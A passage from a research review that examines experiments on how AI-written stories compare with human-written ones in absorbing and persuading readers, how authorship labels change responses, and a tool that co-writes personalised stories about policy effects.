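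### Stories of experience and stories of opinion

Three smaller experiments are sometimes relevant to the same question, but each tested something different as a "narrative" or "personal story".

The experiment in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the texts closest to ordinary stories. An American school district had collected thousands of comments from residents while redrawing the boundaries that decide which school a child attends. The researchers used language models to combine 2,480 of these comments into 124 short first-person stories, each merging several people's experiences into those of one narrator. Human reviewers edited some stories and discarded others.

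The researchers recruited parents from across the United States and analysed responses from 198 of them. Each parent read four texts about school boundaries in one of four versions. One version consisted mainly of events and experiences, one mainly of opinions, and one mixed the two. The fourth presented residents' own comments with little editing.

Parents who read about experiences had more respect for the people whose views the texts represented (3.72 against 3.29 on a five-point scale) and more trust in them (3.64 against 3.26) than parents who read opinions. Parents who read the mixed version also had more respect for these people than parents who read opinions, but not reliably more trust in them. The groups did not differ in how the parents' own positions on school boundaries changed.

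As in the large trial, personal experience gave no advantage in changing opinions. But this experiment was a poor test of persuasion. Every parent read two texts in favour of new boundaries and two against, and reported a position only after reading one of each, so the effects would tend to cancel out. With about 50 people per group, Overney and colleagues could also have missed any difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

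Interviews with 21 people from the school district reveal more about why a story might earn respect without winning agreement. Everyone recognised something in the events of at least one story, but their reactions to the narrators' conclusions varied much more. People who already had strong opinions about the boundaries often accepted that the events were real but rejected the reasoning. One agreed that the problems in a story existed but said redrawing the boundaries would not fix them. In the hospital example, a resident could believe every word about Marta's father and still think more ambulances would be a better use of the money.

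The project also illustrates that a believable story can be inaccurate. The researchers checked 20 of the AI-written stories and judged the narrator believable in 97% of their ratings, but judged that the story cited residents' comments correctly in only 55%.

### Narrative explanations of AI advice

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) uses "narrative" for any explanation in ordinary prose. Its explanations have no characters or plot, and by this report's definitions they are arguments.

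In one study, 320 people made 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw some facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also read an explanation of the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Explanations written in an extremely persuasive style did not reliably increase how often people followed it. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate, apparently because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

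As in the large trial, plain reasons influenced people at least as much as more elaborate rhetoric. The study adds a measure of behaviour, because participants had to act on the advice. But it is not evidence about stories, so a review would be wrong to count it as a study of AI narratives.

### Personal stories in a debate

In Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues' *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the personal stories came from the participants. The researchers assigned each of the 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side. For one of these groups, the model had personal information about the participant. A third group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

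Jiang and colleagues report that people's opinions barely shifted. On a five-point scale, the average change was 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the ordinary debate and 0.93 after the personalised one. These averages ignore direction, so moving away from the model's position counts the same as moving towards it, and some of the change occurs simply because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. All three groups also read arguments against their view. The experiment therefore indicates that debating added little to reading a statement, but it cannot show how much either one persuaded people. In the large trial, conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages, and this experiment's groups of just over 80 people are too small to settle the disagreement.

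The models moved toward their opponents' positions more than the people did, by 1.19 points in the ordinary debates and 1.48 in the personalised ones. An evaluator who assigns a model a position should therefore check that the model maintains it.

Both sides were most likely to change their stance in exchanges where the participant told a personal story. A participant who describes the frightening afternoon their child went missing may talk themselves into a new view of GPS trackers. Or they may already be wavering, which makes them more willing to talk about themselves. The data cannot separate these explanations because nobody randomly assigned participants to tell stories, and neither explanation is evidence that a model's stories persuade.

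The storytelling prompt in the large trial also told models to invite users to share their own experiences. On average, that prompt was no more persuasive than the basic one, which suggests that such invitations don't strongly change people's minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instruction to invite a story, not whether participants told one.

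## Experiments that compare AI-written with human-written stories

The most direct way to test whether a model's stories affect readers as much as a person's is to give some people a story by the model and others a story by a human writer, then compare their reactions. Several research teams have done this since 2023, with conflicting results. Most asked only how absorbing, enjoyable or well written the stories were. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, also measured whether readers adopted the beliefs the stories supported.

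### Beliefs and counterarguing

Chu and Liu ran three preregistered experiments with more than 2,000 people. They took human-written stories that other researchers had used in studies and interventions, and had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, write its own versions from descriptions and materials from those studies. Readers answered questions about transportation, counterarguing and story-consistent beliefs. Chu and Liu also varied what they told readers about the author, independently of who had written the story.

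The table gives Chu and Liu's results for the actual author.

| Experiment | Transportation, AI story compared with human story | Counterarguing, AI story compared with human story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Lower |
| 2 | Lower | Similar |
| 3 | Similar | Lower |

In a University of Florida news release about the research, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu describes AI as weaker than people at writing engaging stories. The experiments only partly support this, because readers were less absorbed in the AI version in just one of the three.

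The AI stories were generally about as persuasive as the human ones. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the experiments. If each had about 670 participants and half read the AI version, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions would be about 0.15 standard deviations either way. Stories usually shift beliefs by only 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations compared with an unrelated text, so an experiment of this size could fail to detect the difference even if the AI story had only half the effect of the human one.

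The results for transportation and counterarguing fit poorly with transportation theory, which predicts that less absorbed readers object more. In the second experiment, readers of the AI story were less absorbed but did not object more. In the other two experiments, they objected less without being more absorbed.

One possible reason the AI stories met less resistance without being clearly more persuasive is that a counterarguing score can reflect dissatisfaction with the writing as well as disagreement with the message. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's command of language and logical coherence help make its stories seem true to life. A story without clumsy sentences or gaps in the plot gives readers less to criticise, but it does not necessarily give them more reason to accept its message.

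The experiments also tested only part of storytelling. ChatGPT worked from descriptions of existing stories, so people had already chosen the characters, the events and the belief that the events were meant to support. This is like giving the model an outline of Marta's story and asking it to write the scenes. The test is realistic, because a campaigner could easily use a model this way, but it does not show whether GPT-4 could have thought of a plot that made the hospital's distance matter.

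In an article carried by the Macau Daily Times, Chu and Liu also report that the AI stories tended to have longer sentences and paragraphs, while the human writers varied their style more. They suggest that asking a model for more varied tones and styles might improve its stories.

### Absorption

With only a few stories, it is hard to tell whether readers are responding to AI writing in general or to one particular text. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by collecting 200 stories. The researchers asked 100 German university students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each about a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes and wrote in a laboratory without internet access. In September 2023, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, without the time limit.

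They then randomly assigned each of 380 people to read one of the stories, so each story had about two readers. Neither the advertisement for the study nor the instructions mentioned AI until the end. The results, on seven-point scales, were as follows.

| Outcome | Student stories | ChatGPT stories | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 | 0.21 in favour of students |
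| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 | 0.04 in favour of ChatGPT |
| Appreciation (finding the story thought-provoking, for example) | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.00 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 | 0.06 in favour of ChatGPT |

Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.042). The researchers tested four outcomes, and a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true difference could be close to zero or fairly large.

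Appel and colleagues had expected the students' stories to vary more in quality than ChatGPT's, but readers' ratings varied about as much for both. This is weak evidence that the stories varied equally in quality. Most of the variation in such ratings comes from differences between readers, and two readers per story are too few to separate a story's quality from its readers' tastes.

The researchers counted certain kinds of words to explain the difference in transportation. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The gap was widest for first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my". The students used about eleven per story, while ChatGPT used fewer than one on average, which suggests it almost never used a first-person narrator. ChatGPT also used more words for positive emotions (5.5% against 3.6%) and fewer words for time, space and movement.

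Pronouns can help readers take a character's point of view. "I found my father on the kitchen floor" places the reader in the kitchen more directly than "Marta found her father on the kitchen floor". In the study's mediation analysis, each extra percentage point of pronouns was associated with a transportation score 0.07 points higher. The two groups of stories differed by about 2.5 percentage points in pronoun use, which would account for 0.18 of the 0.25-point difference in transportation, or roughly 70%.

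This explanation is plausible but unproven. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned stories to readers but did not randomize the pronouns in the stories, so stories with more pronouns may also contain more dialogue or stay closer to one character's thoughts. A stronger test would have a model write each story twice with the same events, once in the first person and once in the third. If the pronouns are responsible, adding one instruction about them to the prompt might have closed most of the gap.

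Length is another possible explanation. The students' stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's 318, with little overlap in length between the two groups. Across all 200 stories, readers found longer ones slightly more absorbing (r = 0.11). However, the students' stories were both longer and more absorbing on average, which would produce a correlation of about 0.09 even if length itself had no effect.

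In the mediation analysis, length accounted for an estimated 0.15 of the 0.25-point gap, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 points in the same direction to 0.33 points in the opposite direction. Appel and colleagues conclude that length was not a significant mediator. But length could still explain the whole gap, because it varied too little among stories by the same kind of author for a precise estimate of its effect. Giving both groups a target length instead of a maximum would have prevented the problem.

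*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) found the opposite with newer stories and far more readers. Its main experiment, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, had 1,682 participants. Each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Readers found the AI stories more absorbing and better written. An earlier version of the paper, with 1,498 readers, reported the same pattern.

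The Italian newspaper Il Foglio reports in *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. These percentages are hard to compare with other results without knowing how much the ratings varied. If their average and spread were similar to those for transportation in Appel and colleagues' experiment, 8% would be about 0.3 standard deviations, an advantage for AI somewhat larger than the students' advantage over GPT-3.5.

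Il Foglio also reports that the AI stories tended to be easier to understand. It quotes the psychologist Cameron Jones, who did not take part in the research and thinks language models learn to write like an average, inoffensive person who appeals to almost everyone. If so, ratings from a broad sample of readers would favour AI stories even if few readers loved them, because a human story that half the readers love and half find confusing could get a lower average than one that everybody finds quite good.

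### Quality and enjoyment

Other comparisons have mainly measured which stories readers prefer. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) compared stories by GPT-4 and by amateur writers on Reddit, written from the same premises. GPT-4's stories scored higher than popular Reddit stories for empathy and narrative complexity, and did not differ reliably on the other aspects of psychological depth. Appel and colleagues discuss an experiment by Raffloer and Green, *Of love & lasers* (2025), in which readers enjoyed romance and science fiction stories by AI more than stories by graduate students.

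Comparisons with famous authors have attracted more attention, but they are often small. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, without naming the authors. The AI stories received slightly higher average ratings, and readers preferred them more often. But two of the three stories were by AI, so about 13 of the 20 readers would have preferred an AI story if they had chosen at random. The experiment is also too small for a precise comparison, and one story cannot represent Moravia's work, let alone human writing in general.

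*Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, in PC Gamer, describes an informal test that the fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran on his blog in 2025. Visitors rated eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. They preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them. The blog's visitors are not typical readers, and writing a good 350-word story takes different skills from writing a good novel. Still, the result suggests that famous authors are not necessarily hard for a model to beat at this length.

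The University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* describes another experiment, which compared a 1,000-word ChatGPT story with a version to which the researchers had added metaphors, similes and vivid imagery. The university concludes that the author may make no difference to the audience. However, both versions had ChatGPT's plot, so the experiment compared two styles of telling one AI-written story. Participants also spent only about three minutes on the story, less time than most people need to read 1,000 words carefully.

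Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used a more demanding human comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They had AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

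When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values below 1 favour the human writers. Ordinary readers had mixed opinions. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. After this, the experts preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing habits typical of AI writing, such as frequent clichés.

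The experiment shows that results from an ordinary chatbot can greatly underestimate what a model can do after further training. It also shows that the choice of readers matters, since the experts disliked the prompted passages much more clearly than ordinary readers did. The fine-tuned models wrote passages in an established author's style, so the experiment does not show that they could plan a good story.

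### Why the results conflict

The table sets out the main differences between these studies. Only Chu and Liu measured beliefs.

| Study | AI model | Human writers | Stories | Readers | Result for the AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Writers of stories from earlier research | One or a few per experiment | Over 2,000 in three experiments | Less absorbing in one experiment, similar in two; generally as persuasive |
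| Appel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Students | 100 by AI, 100 by people | 380 | Less absorbing, equally enjoyable |
| Sears and Weisberg | ChatGPT | Writers of three short stories | 3 by AI, 3 by people | 1,682 | More absorbing, higher quality |
| Farrell | ChatGPT-4o | Alberto Moravia | 2 by AI, 1 by a person | 20 | Slightly higher ratings |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Prompted models and fine-tuned ChatGPT | Trained creative writers | Passages in the styles of 50 authors | 159 | Experts preferred people to prompted models, but fine-tuned ChatGPT to people |

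Newer models probably write better stories, but the table is only weak evidence of this. Stories by GPT-3.5, the oldest model, were less absorbing than students' stories, while the ChatGPT stories in Sears and Weisberg's experiment did better than the human ones. However, GPT-4's stories were less absorbing than the human ones in one of Chu and Liu's experiments, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts preferred trained writers to prompted models. Appel and colleagues say that the gap they found may shrink with newer models, but that more recent comparisons conflict. The studies also used different human writers, lengths, subjects and languages, any of which could have affected the results.

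The quality of the human stories affects these comparisons at least as much as the age of the model. GPT-4 beat popular Reddit stories on empathy and complexity, but in Chu and Liu's experiments it was at best level with the human stories on absorption. The two studies addressed somewhat different questions, but the same model can clearly look better or worse depending on which human stories it is compared with. The claim that AI writes better stories than people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, and how much time and motivation they had. The students in Appel and colleagues' study wrote for course credit in under an hour, while a professional could spend a week on a story of that length.

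The number of stories may explain even more of the disagreement. Some stories are more absorbing than others, whoever writes them. When the researchers behind the short Transportation Scale tested two ordinary stories, average scores differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Suppose that stories by the same kind of author vary in this way, with a standard deviation of 0.3 relative to the spread among readers. If a study uses n stories by AI and n by people, the choice of stories alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of

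0.3 × √(2 / n)

That is 0.42 with one story of each kind, 0.24 with three and 0.04 with 100. Matching the stories' themes or plots would reduce these figures, but adding more readers would not. With three stories of each kind, even a difference of 0.3 standard deviations could easily arise because the researchers happened to pick three good AI stories or three weak human ones. Sears and Weisberg's result is therefore good evidence about their six stories but much weaker evidence about AI fiction in general.

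By contrast, Appel and colleagues' experiment used 100 AI-written and 100 human-written stories, so luck in choosing them can have had little influence on the result. But it had only 380 readers and used a model from 2023.

Most of the stories were also short. Lawrence's had about 350 words, and Appel and colleagues set a limit of 400. A model can keep a story of that length consistent without using much earlier text. In a longer story, it would also have to develop characters and keep track of the plot, and readers might notice repetition that they would miss in a single page. None of these comparisons settles whether the results apply to novels. They could be too favourable to AI for these reasons, or too unfavourable if a model can use the extra length to build characters that readers care about.

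A cleaner test of progress would use the same prompts and the same human stories with several generations of models. Appel and colleagues have published their materials, so other researchers could give the 100 prompts to a current model and collect new ratings for both sets of stories. If the new AI stories were more absorbing than the students' stories, the improvement would have to come from the model or from story length, and the researchers could hold length constant. Without such a test, evaluators should treat the published results as estimates, probably low ones, for particular older models.

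### What ratings of absorption and quality imply about persuasion

Appel and colleagues found a difference of 0.21 standard deviations in transportation. In van Laer and colleagues' meta-analysis, transportation correlated with beliefs at 0.26. If that whole correlation were causal, the students' stories would have been more persuasive than ChatGPT's by

0.21 × 0.26 ≈ 0.05

standard deviations, or about 1.4 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. An experiment would need more than 10,000 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The true figure is probably smaller, because the correlation is unlikely to be entirely causal. Using the much weaker link that Oschatz and Marker estimated (0.05), the difference would be only about 0.01 standard deviations.

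The same reasoning applies to Sears and Weisberg's result. If their AI stories were 0.3 standard deviations more absorbing, the expected gain in persuasion would be at most about 0.08, or 2 points. The conflict between the two studies is important for comparing AI and human storytelling, but makes little difference to estimates of how much AI stories can change beliefs.

Chu and Liu's second experiment suggests the same thing. Readers were less transported into the AI story, yet AI stories across the research were generally about as persuasive as human ones. An evaluator who measured only transportation might have concluded, without good grounds, that the AI story was less persuasive.

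Ratings of quality and enjoyment are even less informative about persuasion, because a reader can admire a story's style without accepting anything it implies. They may be more useful for predicting how many people a story will reach, since bored readers stop reading. But these experiments assigned stories to people, so the ratings are only a rough guide to which stories people would choose or finish.

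Another problem is that Appel and colleagues asked for a story that was as entertaining as possible, with no belief for it to convey. A story about a creative saleswoman may not imply anything that a reader could agree or disagree with. If researchers had asked ChatGPT to make readers want to keep the Mill Street hospital open, it might have had a doctor explain the county budget, or ended with a speech about the importance of local services. Such a story could be less absorbing than one written purely to entertain, and readers would more easily recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

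The cheerful tone of GPT-3.5's stories could be a handicap for the same reason. Marta's story depends on readers imagining what would have happened if the hospital had been fifty minutes away. An AI-written version that passed quickly over the danger to get to the wedding might be pleasant and rated well, but give readers no particular reason to care about the hospital.

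## Experiments that change only who the reader thinks the author is

Outside an experiment, readers often have some idea of who wrote a story, and that idea can change how they respond to the same words. To measure this effect, researchers give everyone the same text and randomly vary the authorship label. Half the readers of Marta's story might see a note crediting a local writer, and the other half one crediting an AI model. Apart from chance, any difference in how the groups respond must come from what they believe about the author.

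This design does not measure how well AI writes. It also usually compares an AI label with a human one, so the result combines any dislike of AI with any extra goodwill towards a human author.

### Absorption in stories with an AI label

*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) reports two such experiments, both run before the release of ChatGPT. In the first, 325 German readers read one of two human-written short stories, about a couple's final goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Beforehand, half saw a line about an author called Mika J. Baker, and half saw a short explanation of how AI systems generate new stories from the structures of existing ones. Transportation averaged 4.91 on the seven-point scale with the human label and 4.35 with the AI label (d = 0.45). That is about twice the gap Appel and colleagues later found between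 stories actually written by students and stories actually written by ChatGPT.

The second experiment had 489 American readers and added science fiction. The AI label lowered transportation by 0.44 standard deviations overall. Messingschlager and Appel report a d of 0.45 for contemporary fiction and 0.17 for science fiction, where the label's effect was not statistically significant. These two figures look too low, because their average is 0.31, well below the overall 0.44. Recalculating them from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes, gives about 0.63 and 0.24. The label therefore seems to have mattered less for science fiction, but the experiment doesn't show that it had no effect there.

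Messingschlager and Appel's explanation is that people credit AI with some ability to plan and act but not with feelings or experience. Readers may therefore doubt that an AI could write truthfully about a couple parting, but find it a more natural author for a story about a robot. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. Readers' openness to experience, affinity for technology and attitude towards AI did not reliably change the effect of the label.

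In the first experiment, Messingschlager and Appel excluded 71 of the 423 people recruited who could not correctly recall the supposed author. The results therefore cover only readers who noticed and remembered the label. The share who miss a label could easily be higher on a busy website.

### Sixteen experiments on the penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of label experiments, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants. Participants read a poem or a piece of prose, nearly always written by ChatGPT, and were told that either an AI or a person had written it. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. If the ratings had the same average and spread as the transportation scores in Messingschlager and Appel's second experiment,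 this drop would be about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.23 standard deviations.

Raj and colleagues tried many ways of removing this penalty, but none worked reliably. They varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. They asked some participants to judge the text as art and others to judge its objective quality. Some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional abilities of AI, and others were introduced to an AI with a name, a gender and a picture. Dolan (2026) explains in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the label made people's judgements more negative rather than producing mixed feelings.

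A few of these attempts seemed to matter at first. In one experiment, with 2,739 people, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens, but a follow-up with 3,510 people did not confirm this. Giving the AI human traits increased the penalty in one experiment but made no difference in the next two. With so many tests, some will be significant by chance. Similar caution applies to Messingschlager and Appel's science fiction result, particularly since robot characters did not reliably reduce the penalty in the follow-up.

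The penalty applies even to good writing. One of the 16 experiments used five prize-winning short stories by people, and readers found them less appealing with an AI label. That label and one crediting a person who had used AI each lowered the ratings by 0.39 points. Losing a famous name doesn't explain the penalty, because the human label in most of the experiments credited only "a participant in a prior study".

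Raj and colleagues' preferred explanation for the penalty is that an AI label makes a text seem less authentic. This happened in every experiment that measured authenticity, and adjusting for it made the remaining penalty statistically non-significant. But readers judged the authenticity and appeal of the same text in the same session, so a general dislike of AI writing could have lowered both.

### Ratings compared with time and money

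Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, collected ratings, which require no sacrifice from readers, and also measured what people would give up to keep reading. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown and were told that the story was representative of his writing. Half were also told that ChatGPT had written it, leaving the other half to assume that Brown had.

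The story broke off partway through. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. Abel and Johnson drew a price at random, and only people who had offered at least that much got to read the ending, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. The money and time people offered differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes between the groups. Reading time was about 2% shorter with the AI label, but the difference was not reliable. Even among the roughly 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing, offers were about the same with or without the AI label, although the label lowered their ratings by half a standard deviation.

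Abel and Johnson conclude that a bias in ratings may not carry over into behaviour. Their data support this only weakly, because the expected change in behaviour was small to begin with. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower offers by about

0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents

The margin of error, worked out from the published p-value, was roughly 2 cents either way, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the modest drop expected from the ratings. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, people could give up ten cents to read another text, and the label again made no significant difference. That experiment had 864 participants, so it could also have missed a small effect.

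Participants made their offers after reading part of the story, when they already knew whether they wanted to find out how it ended. Abel and Johnson's experiment therefore could not detect whether a label on a book cover or at the top of a post might put people off before they start. The AI label may also have changed how people read the story, since those who saw it were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line.

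### Whether the label also reduces belief change

Most of these experiments did not measure whether readers came to believe what the story implied. The table compares the results for stories labeled as AI-written with those for stories labeled as human-written.

| Experiments | Participants | Absorption or ratings | Time or money | Story-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messingschlager and Appel | 325 and 489 | Transportation lower by 0.45 and 0.44 SD | – | – |
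| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 in 16 experiments | Ratings 6.2% lower | No reliable difference (one experiment) | – |
| Abel and Johnson | 654 | Ratings lower by 0.28 SD | No reliable difference | – |
| Sears and Weisberg | 1,682 | Ratings lower | – | – |
| Chu and Liu | Over 2,000 in three experiments | Transportation lower | – | Lower |

Chu and Liu's experiments compared real AI and human texts, and also labelled half of the stories as AI-written and half as human-written. Readers who saw the AI label were less absorbed, argued more against the story and agreed less with the beliefs it supported. In Discover's *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI*, Chu and Liu say that the label made stories less appealing and readers more sceptical, whether a person or an AI had written them.

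This is the best evidence that a label can weaken a story's influence, and the effect was probably not trivial. A difference has to reach about 0.15 standard deviations to be statistically significant in an experiment of this size, or about 0.09 in all three experiments combined. Even 0.09 would be a noticeable part of a typical story's effect.

The label probably still lowers belief much less than it lowers transportation. By the same calculation as for the students' and ChatGPT's stories, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations in transportation would lower beliefs by 0.02 to 0.12 standard deviations. A label could also affect beliefs in other ways, such as by prompting readers to look for mistakes.

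The evidence that labels protect people is weaker for open arguments. In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, participants read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved. With about 530 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a reduction of a point or two, but not the loss of most of the effect.

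Both findings may be right. If people think AI can reason but cannot feel, an AI label should weaken a story about a frightened daughter more than it weakens an argument for a policy. The label in the policy experiment also described the model as an expert, which may have reassured readers. Alternatively, the effect in Chu and Liu's experiments may be too small for an experiment the size of the policy one to detect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a single experiment that gives people either a story or an argument for the same position and assigns the label at random.

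For now, the drop in ratings can't be used to measure how well the label protects readers from persuasion. A reader can rate Marta's story as inauthentic because of its label and still conclude that four minutes to a hospital is better than fifty. Chu and Liu's result suggests only that fewer readers would do so.

### Readers who see no label

Sears and Weisberg told each reader that either a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed people had written. Il Foglio reports that the preference for AI-written stories was especially strong when readers mistakenly thought a person had written them. A campaigner who publishes a model's story under a person's name creates the same situation.

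Most label experiments have no unlabelled group, so they cannot show how readers respond when nobody mentions the author. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) included such a group. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of those styles. 556 people each read several pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style.

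| What participants saw | Share of choices for GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No authorship labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

People chose GPT-4's passages 7.5 percentage points less often with correct labels than with no labels, and 13.7 points less often with correct labels than with swapped ones. An experiment that compares only an AI label with a human label may therefore overstate the effect of a disclosure rule, which would add an AI label where there had been none. However, people here chose between two labelled passages, which probably made authorship more prominent than it is when someone reads a single story. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 language models, whose choices shifted by 34.3 points, which is a good reason to hide authorship from models that judge stories.

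Without a label, many readers cannot identify AI fiction. In other experiments by Sears and Weisberg, participants read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to tell which was which. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that accuracy ranged from about 40% to 52%, when guessing would give 50%. A score as low as 40% suggests that readers noticed a difference but mistook the AI's style for a person's. People who knew fiction well did no better than others, but people with more experience of AI systems were more accurate.

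Other tests had similar results. PC Gamer reports that in Mark Lawrence's blog test, the 964 voters as a group correctly judged whether AI or a human wrote three of the eight stories, got three wrong, and were split on the other two. Among 69 professional translators who tried to tell AI-written Italian stories from a human-written one, about as many got it backwards as got it right. All these tests used short texts, and every participant knew that AI had written some of them. Someone reading a story in a magazine or a social media feed has less reason to wonder whether AI wrote it.

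Writers also have good reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors accused of using AI have lost publishing deals or seen shops withdraw their books. Raj and colleagues found the same penalty for AI-assisted writing, so a writer who only edited a model's draft would have a similar motive not to disclose it. A campaign that wants its story to persuade has even less to gain from labeling it as AI-written.

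### What an evaluation measures with and without disclosure

An evaluation that tells readers a model wrote the story measures the combined effect of the text and of what people currently think about AI. If Marta's story moved readers by 6 points without a label and by 4 points with one, both figures would be correct. The first would estimate the story's effect if someone published it without disclosure, and the second its effect under a disclosure rule that everyone obeyed and every reader noticed.

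The labelled figure is also likely to become outdated sooner. Raj and colleagues ran their experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and the University of Michigan notes that the penalty could persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common. If an evaluator repeated a labelled test two years later and found a larger effect, they could not tell whether the model had improved or readers had stopped minding that an AI wrote the story.

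Readers who see no label will still guess who wrote the story. A consent form that mentions AI, like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, may lead some of them to suspect a model. If readers of the study's human-written stories see the same form, some of them will suspect a model too, and the penalty for suspected AI authorship will then apply to both kinds of story.

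## Stories fitted to the reader or written with the reader

A printed story has the same plot for every reader, but a model can build a plot from a reader's answers to questions about their job, family and routines, and then write the story with them. A resident of Marta's town could get a story about her own father and the drive from her own street.

Such a story might persuade by increasing psychological closeness, which is how near an event or risk feels to the reader's own life. Closeness differs from transportation, which is absorption in a story. A reader can be absorbed in a story about a shipwreck without feeling at risk of drowning, or feel close to a hospital closure after reading a dull notice about it.

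### How the As-If Machine builds a story

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, describe a website that helps people write about their own lives as if some event had happened to them. It has four components, each a language model with its own instructions. Participants first fill in a form, which in an experiment on science funding asked about their greatest health concern, their finances and a typical Friday afternoon. The components then use the answers:

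1. The Initializer writes an opening in which the event begins in the participant's life.
2. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect this participant.
3. The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a short plot.
4. The Autocompleter reads the participant's profile, the plot and the text so far, and suggests the next few words whenever the participant pauses.

Participants see only the opening and continue the story themselves. They can press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. For someone worried about heart disease, the story might start with a phone call to book a cardiologist. The scheduler explains that the earliest appointment is 14 months away because the hospital has lost a federal grant for training specialists.

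The components show a policy's effects through events rather than arguing for it. The Autocompleter also avoids describing the writer's feelings, because early testers objected when it gave them emotions they did not have. Participants supplied the feelings themselves. Their own text had more first-person pronouns and negative emotion than the suggestions they accepted, which mostly added settings and scenario details. Having participants write part of the story may help with a weakness of the ChatGPT stories that Appel and colleagues tested, which almost never had a first-person narrator.

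### The two experiments

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with American adults, one on science funding (1,007 people) and one on cyberattacks against satellites (894 people). They randomly assigned about a third of each sample to write about the issue with an AI for six or seven minutes, and another third to read an expert-written story. The science funding story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and the satellite story was a NATO workshop scenario about daily life after an attack. The rest used the AI to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours.

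Everyone then rated how close the issue felt and answered questions about policy. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row follows from the other two.

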